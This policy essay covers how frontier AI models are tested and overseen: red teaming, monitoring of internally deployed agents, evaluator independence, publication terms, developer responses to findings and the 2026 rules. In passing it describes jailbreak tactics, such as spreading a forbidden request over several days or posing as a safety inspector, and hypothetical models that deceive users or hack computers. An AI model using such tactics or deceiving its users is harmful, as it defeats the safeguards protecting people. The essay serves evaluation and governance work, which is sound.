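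An audit should therefore be the main method for this risk, ideally combined with red teaming of the monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting serious activity, and its staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they are expected to pause the run. An auditor can check how often they met those limits. A red team can stage an unannounced attack and measure how much an agent gets done in that hour. Impact research adds little beyond incident records, which are available only after harm has occurred.

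### Fitting the methods into a schedule

During training, developers can run benchmarks and automated attacks on each new version, since neither needs much human time. External red teamers can start on early versions too, as ten did with GPT-4o. If the risk comes from internal use, auditors need to be involved during training. California's SB 53 already separates reporting of this risk from product releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the law's requirement that leading developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

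The weeks before release are best used for external red teaming of a nearly finished system and for checking that earlier repairs still work. Evaluators often have very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other arrangements have allowed more than 20 business days. Evaluators with less than a week mostly have to use tests they already have, but with more time they can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again.

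Charnock and colleagues also suggest matching access to how much the model has changed. For a minor update, outsiders may need only to send prompts and read the replies. For a large jump in capability, they should get some access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. If the release decision depends on their results, they may need full access, including the ability to train the model further. This would reserve the most expensive assessments for the models that most need them.

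After release, researchers can study real users, and red teamers can attack the system the public uses, with account bans in place. A developer can also release in stages and gather evidence between the first release and the full one. DALL-E 3's early users made more than 100,000 requests before the full launch, and OpenAI used the data to strengthen its protections. GPT-4o's text version came out before its voice version, and METR and Apollo Research did their assessments in between.

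Benchmarks fit almost any release schedule. Automated red teaming fits if the tools are ready, and external red teaming fits if the developer has already found the experts and signed the contracts. An audit fits only if the developer and auditor agreed on access and a standard months earlier. A trial of long-term effects doesn't fit, so the developer has to start it on an earlier model or run it after release.

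### Four weeks and $200,000

Suppose a small developer wants to give its chatbot a memory, so that it can recall what a user said weeks ago. It has four weeks and $200,000, and experts cost $150 an hour. It could spend the money like this:

| When | Step | Cost | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Run existing benchmarks on the old and new versions | $5,000 | Shows whether the update damaged anything, before experts spend time on it |
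| Days 4–10 | Ten outside experts explore the memory feature for 40 hours each | $60,000 | Nobody yet knows what a test of memory should contain |
| Days 11–17 | Build automated attacks from their findings, with 100 hours of expert labelling to check the judge | $40,000 | The findings supply the goals, and the labels show whether the counts mean anything |
| Days 18–21 | Repair the safeguards and rerun every test | Staff time | The automated tests show which repairs worked |
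| Days 22–26 | Five new experts attack the repaired version for 40 hours each | $30,000 | The saved tests contain only failures that the first team found |
| Days 22–28 | An outside reviewer examines the evidence for the release decision | $20,000 | The reviewer needs finished results, including those of the new team |
| After release | Follow a sample of users for signs of dependence | $45,000 | The effect takes longer than four weeks to appear |

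The benchmarks might show no change, because most of their prompts are single messages that never use the memory. An expert might discover that the chatbot grants a forbidden request if the user spreads it over several days. Engineers could then use automated attacks to try thousands of variations and find that this works with medical topics but seldom with weapons, so they would know where to concentrate.

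If the developer had started with automated attacks, the software would probably have spent the first two weeks on single conversations, because nobody had set it up to account for the days between them. If the developer had spent the whole budget on one large red team, it would have had more than 1,300 hours of expert time but no money to have new people check the repairs. Using the same experts again would be cheaper, since they know the system, but they would tend to return to the weaknesses they already know.

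This plan has almost no slack. If the second team breaks the chatbot on day 25, the developer can't repair it and test it again by day 28. The developer should decide at the start which results would delay the launch, and whether it could release the update with the memory switched off. It should also protect the $45,000 for the user study, because it will be tempted to spend that money if it goes over budget before launch.

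The plan depends on the risk. If the update let an agent work unsupervised on the company's own servers, the reviewer would have to start on the first day with the monitoring records, and the user study would make little sense.

### When every method shares a blind spot

The main objection to combining methods is that five good results can be less reassuring than they look, because all five methods may rely on the same threat model. If the developer's threat model covers only novices, the red teamers pose as novices, the automated attacker gets novices' goals, the benchmark contains novices' questions, and the trial recruits novices. None of these tests measures how much the system would help a trained chemist who wants to learn virology. An auditor who checks the developer against its own threat model won't notice the gap either.

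Suppose each of three methods misses 20 per cent of the flaws that fall within the threat model, independently of the others. Together they miss only 0.8 per cent of these flaws. But if one flaw in ten falls outside the threat model, the developer misses about 11 per cent of all flaws. Adding two more methods with the same threat model would reduce that only to about 10 per cent. Comparing the methods' findings wouldn't reveal the flaws outside the threat model.

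Defenders of the combined approach reply that outsiders bring their own threat models. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation". The biologists who tested its models, for example, came up with their own scenarios. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can expose a company's blind spots, particularly if they can see its internal results and methods.

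Hiring several firms to assess a model adds little if they all use the developer's prompts, tools and list of risks. In 2026, OpenAI began asking assessors who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, and it advises them on how to get the strongest performance from the models. This should keep weak tests from making a model look harmless, but assessors could all overlook the same thing if they treat the baseline as the whole test.

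Diversity also makes results harder to compare, because assessors choose their own questions. A developer can get some of the benefit of diversity with little extra effort by changing the order of work. In the memory example, the ten experts could spend their first day using the chatbot and writing down what worries them, before they see the company's list of risks. That would use 80 of their 400 hours, and any concern missing from the company's list would be worth a closer look.

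## Independence, publication and what developers do with findings

Outsiders can correct a developer's blind spots only if they are free to report what they find and someone acts on it. Suppose a virologist finds that a chatbot explains a dangerous laboratory step to anyone who poses as a safety inspector. How far the public can trust her account and whether it makes anyone safer depend on who chose and paid her, which version of the chatbot she could use, whether she may publish, and whether the developer has to respond.

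Independence, publication and what developers do with findings differ among invited red teamers, contracted evaluators (who work under a formal agreement but usually bring their own methods), government institutes such as AISI and CAISI, and researchers who test the public product without asking permission.

| | Who selects and pays | Who grants access | Who may publish | What obliges the developer to respond |
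|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invited red teamers** | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer | Its own policies |
| **Contracted evaluators** | The developer selects; some evaluators refuse payment | The developer | The evaluator, often only with the developer's approval | Its own policies and any promise in the agreement |
| **Government institutes** | The government | The developer, mostly by voluntary agreement | The institute, within the terms of its access | Its own policies, unless the government has legal powers |
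| **Uninvited researchers** | The researchers and their funders | Nobody: they use what the public can use | The researchers, at some legal risk | Usually nothing |

Researchers who work without a developer's invitation have the most freedom but the least access. To get more access, outside researchers usually have to give the developer more say over the results.

### Who selects and pays

Developers do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. The other 166 or so came from a small group of outside organisations that recur across developers, and some of these organisations receive money from developers they help evaluate. The paper could count only funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

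In November 2025, OpenAI published the principles behind its agreements with outside assessors, along with excerpts from the contracts. The company offers to pay all the assessors, directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline payment. No payment depends on the results.

This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors still depend on repeat business. An assessor that earns half its income from one developer can collect the full fee for a harsh report and still worry that the developer will hire someone else next time. That worry may lead it to soften the report's wording, even if the developer never threatens to take its business elsewhere.

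AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, tries to deal with this. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, though most of its five conditions would suit any contracted assessor:

1. Evaluators are independent. They keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings. No AI developer owns or governs them.
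2. Each developer uses several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding they can rely on after an unflattering result.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

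OpenAI's terms meet the condition on rewards but include nothing like the secure funding in the fourth condition. A single developer would find it hard to provide such funding anyway, since it would still control the money. Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, FAR.AI and METR, so they have an interest in secure funding for evaluators, but the worry about repeat business is still reasonable.

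Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on developers for money. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are, so its main client is the state. But a government can have reasons to go easy on a company, such as wanting it to invest in the country.

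Some critics think the arrangement favours developers. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but are not, and that their work moves the burden of proof away from the companies. The second complaint is harder to answer, because if outsiders have a week to show that a model is dangerous and fail, the company can release it without having shown that it is safe. A safety case puts the burden back on the developer only if someone has the authority to reject it.

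Evaluation reports seldom give readers enough information to judge the evaluators' independence. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and others by outside organisations. Only three explained how the evaluators were chosen, what conflicts of interest they had or what contract governed the work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that the field's independence was still in question as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their use of outside evaluators.

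### Who grants access

Developers control access to everything except the released product. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that government bodies and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards in place. In those cases, nobody outside the company could check its claims about the model without them.

Access has improved since then. OpenAI still offers outsiders public or release-ready models by default, but it supplies helpful-only models and private information when it considers them necessary for a critical safety question. Under the Forum's letter, employee-level access would be the minimum. That would remove most of OpenAI's discretion and provide much more access than its embedded assessors received in November.

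A developer cannot dismiss a government institute, but where access is voluntary, the developer can stop providing it. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result may therefore worry about losing access to the next model. A legal right of access would remove that worry.

Even full access doesn't guarantee useful results, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes in its title.

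### Who may publish

OpenAI's contract excerpts let assessors use their work for noncommercial research and education. Assessors need permission to reveal confidential information and OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing approval.

The definition of confidential information covers the output of any version or snapshot of a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Suppose an assessor finds in June that a snapshot deceives users, and OpenAI trains the model further before launching it in August. The June snapshot never becomes public, so the finding stays confidential after the launch unless OpenAI agrees to release it. The same would apply to a finding from a helpful-only version.

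A second excerpt, written for researchers, is less restrictive. Non-commercial researchers may publish results from the generally available version, and most information other than trade secrets stops being confidential after two years. By then, the developer has usually replaced the model several times.

The terms of the supplier agreement are confidential, so an assessor would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what the company could veto. This may be one reason so few evaluation reports describe their contracts. OpenAI partly solved this problem for its own assessors by publishing the excerpts.

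Requiring prior approval has not stopped outside assessors from publishing. METR and the security company Irregular published reports on GPT-5 after OpenAI's review, as Apollo Research did on o1. But outsiders cannot know how many reports OpenAI refused, delayed or asked assessors to soften.

The Forum's letter would replace prior approval with redaction. A developer could ask an evaluator to remove material for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A company could no longer stop a report by not replying, as it can under prior approval, though the published report might have gaps.

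Four developers have already accepted something close to this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without their approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. The paper also discusses exit clauses, which make developers more willing to take part but can let them block publication of adverse findings. If ten companies agreed to an assessment on those terms and the three with the worst results withdrew, the public would see only the seven better results.

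Published findings often lack detail. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and they cite analyses suggesting that reporting quality has fallen over time. Governments can also be vague. In 2024 AISI published results on four leading models without naming them, so readers could not ask a particular company what it had done about the findings on its model.

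Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies rarely make standard claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Until evaluators agree on such methods, other researchers need to see the evidence behind a verdict and debate it.

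### Researchers nobody invited

Uninvited researchers don't need a developer's approval to publish, but their testing may break the developer's terms of use. AI companies commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, which is what a red teamer does. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. Many researchers who find a flaw never report it. Others tell one developer and ignore the rest, although the same flaw may affect several companies' models. The paper proposes a process with four parts:

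- Researchers follow a checklist for good-faith testing and describe the flaw on a standard form.
- Developers adopt legal language that protects researchers who act in good faith, often called a safe harbour.
- Developers offer bounties for flaws.
- A new Disclosure Coordination Center sends each report to everyone the flaw affects.

The imaginary virologist could then test the chatbot with less fear of a lawsuit, and she would need to write up the safety inspector trick only once. If the trick also worked on four other companies' chatbots, the center would tell all five companies. At present she might write only to the first company, leaving the other four chatbots open to anyone who thought of the same trick.

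The best argument for a safe harbour is that a ban on testing deters university researchers, who have to think about their careers and their employers' lawyers, but not criminals, who break the terms of use anyway.

A well-written safe harbour would protect people based on their conduct, so a criminal could not qualify just by claiming to do research. Anyone who extracted dangerous instructions and posted them online would lose the protection, whatever their profession. The coordination center is a more serious problem because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models. It would need tight security, and for the most dangerous flaws it might have to tell companies that a problem exists before sending them the method.

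A safe harbour also doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records, though it would make the work in the bottom row of the table safer for them.

### What became of 1,120 findings

Until recently there was little evidence on whether developers act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues collected some in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

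They then applied a series of definitions, which determine what the headline number means:

1. A finding is *adverse* if it is an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and may pose a credible safety hazard, judged by leading developers' own public safety frameworks. This left 211 findings.
2. A finding is *significant* if it meets risk criteria that the researchers set in advance. There were 179 of these.
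3. A response counts if it is specific and proportionate. The company must have publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Of the 179 significant findings, 154 (86 per cent) had no such response. The other 25 did.

The third definition is demanding. If an institute reported the safety inspector trick and the company announced a month later that it had "strengthened biological safeguards", that wouldn't count, because the company neither described a specific change nor connected it with the finding. It would count if the company described a new filter and credited the institute. A company that fixed the flaw immediately but didn't announce it would be recorded in the same way as one that ignored it.

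The 86 per cent therefore does not measure the share of dangers that developers left in place, which nobody outside the companies knows. Fewer than half of the significant findings went unfixed only if companies silently fixed at least 65 (42 per cent) of the 154 that have no publicly credited fix. That is possible, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about a jailbreak that might work on other products, and a new model often replaces an old one before anybody writes up the repair.

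The way the study collected findings could bias the result in either direction. Because it started from published reports, it may have missed flaws that red teams reported privately and developers fixed before launch. It would also have missed alarming results that developers stopped assessors from publishing. In addition, developers had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

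Casper had signed the Forum's letter two months earlier, so he already had a view about oversight, but the study's main conclusion is modest. It found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. This is a serious failing even if most of the flaws were fixed. When a developer doesn't disclose a fix, customers, regulators and the researcher who found the flaw can't tell whether it was fixed or ignored, and other developers can't learn from the fix.

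Governments did little better. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

They also compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A modest version would require a developer to reply to each significant finding by a set date, say whether it accepts the finding and what it will do, and let the original assessor check the repair. The reply could go to a regulator in confidence if publishing it would help attackers.

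A threshold for significance would help with the objection developers might raise, that a duty to respond would bring them too many trivial or mistaken reports. The Belfer study's 179 findings, spread over three and a half years and several companies, are also a manageable number. A better objection is that developers would invite fewer outsiders if every finding created work, which is a reason to pair the duty to respond with a duty to grant access.

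### Findings that changed something

OpenAI has changed several products in response to outside testing. It fixed ChatGPT Agent after CAISI attacked it, strengthened DALL-E against visual synonyms, added a check on GPT-4o's voice, and changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI jailbroke the model.

Other findings changed a test or a document. Outside reviewers persuaded OpenAI to alter the hostile training in its gpt-oss experiment. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had read five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A better risk report may affect the company's next decision, though it does not directly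 protect anyone.

The changes to products were mostly narrow technical repairs. Engineers can fix a software bug or a gap in a filter in days, and the company gains by fixing it. If an assessor concludes that the company should train its next model more slowly, following that advice would cost the company much more. The product cases also come mainly from OpenAI's own accounts, so they don't provide an estimate that can be compared with the 86 per cent.

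### What the rules require in December 2026

Lawmakers and governments have begun to put some of these conditions into rules. The main rules differ in which methods they specify and in whether a developer has to act on a bad result.

| Rule | Legal force | Methods it names | Must the developer act on a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Yes, if the finding reveals a systemic risk |
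| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the Act | Red teaming, benchmarks, uplift studies and independent outside evaluation | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable under the signatory's own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Third-party assessment, which developers must disclose but need not commission | Only as far as its own published framework commits it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
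| White House Accord | Voluntary | Outside audit or evaluation, besides internal checks | Yes on paper, but nobody can enforce it |

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must evaluate their models, carry out and document adversarial testing, mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Adversarial testing covers red teaming by people or software, inside or outside the company. The duty to mitigate doesn't depend on who found the risk, so an uninvited researcher's discovery could trigger it, but the developer doesn't have to reply to the researcher. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties.

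The code of practice is more specific. It requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It also bars signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who follow set rules, which amounts to a limited safe harbour. The code is weakest on access because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. A developer and an evaluator could disagree in good faith about whether a week with the finished model is enough.

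California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used none could say so and still comply. But a developer could face a civil penalty if its framework promises to act on outside findings and it fails to do so. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

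A law that holds a company to its own promises is weak if the promises are weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers had published fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's framework 90 per cent for its commitments to share evaluation results, but 50 per cent for replication by third parties, because the framework did not require it. A developer might also respond to California's law by promising less.

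New York's RAISE Act follows California's model and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state specifically requires developers to respond to outside findings.

President Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The team and the committee are both supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

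The two-page Accord is more explicit about acting on findings than either state law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that its scope and enforcement were unclear on the day of the signing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line from the Accord that leaves open the possibility of writing its steps into law later.

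The choice of auditor is another gap. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm writes about a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still fair, because a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

### How a rule on assessment can fail

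Making outside assessment compulsory doesn't guarantee its quality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI tools used in hiring. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An employer can comply fully with a law like that and still make the decisions that worried lawmakers, because the law doesn't cover them.

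A rule for chatbots could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a law required an annual audit of how often a company's main chatbot refuses dangerous questions about biology. The company could pass every year while its coding agent, which the audit didn't cover, broke into other people's computers, and while lonely users became dependent on the chatbot. It could then show its certificate to a court or to a worried customer, who without the law would at least have known that nobody had checked.

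Lawmakers could reduce this danger by naming the risk an assessment must address and letting assessors choose the method. They would still have to decide who may be an assessor, and an early mistake there could be hard to undo, because the firms that qualify under the first rules will have a commercial interest in keeping those rules.
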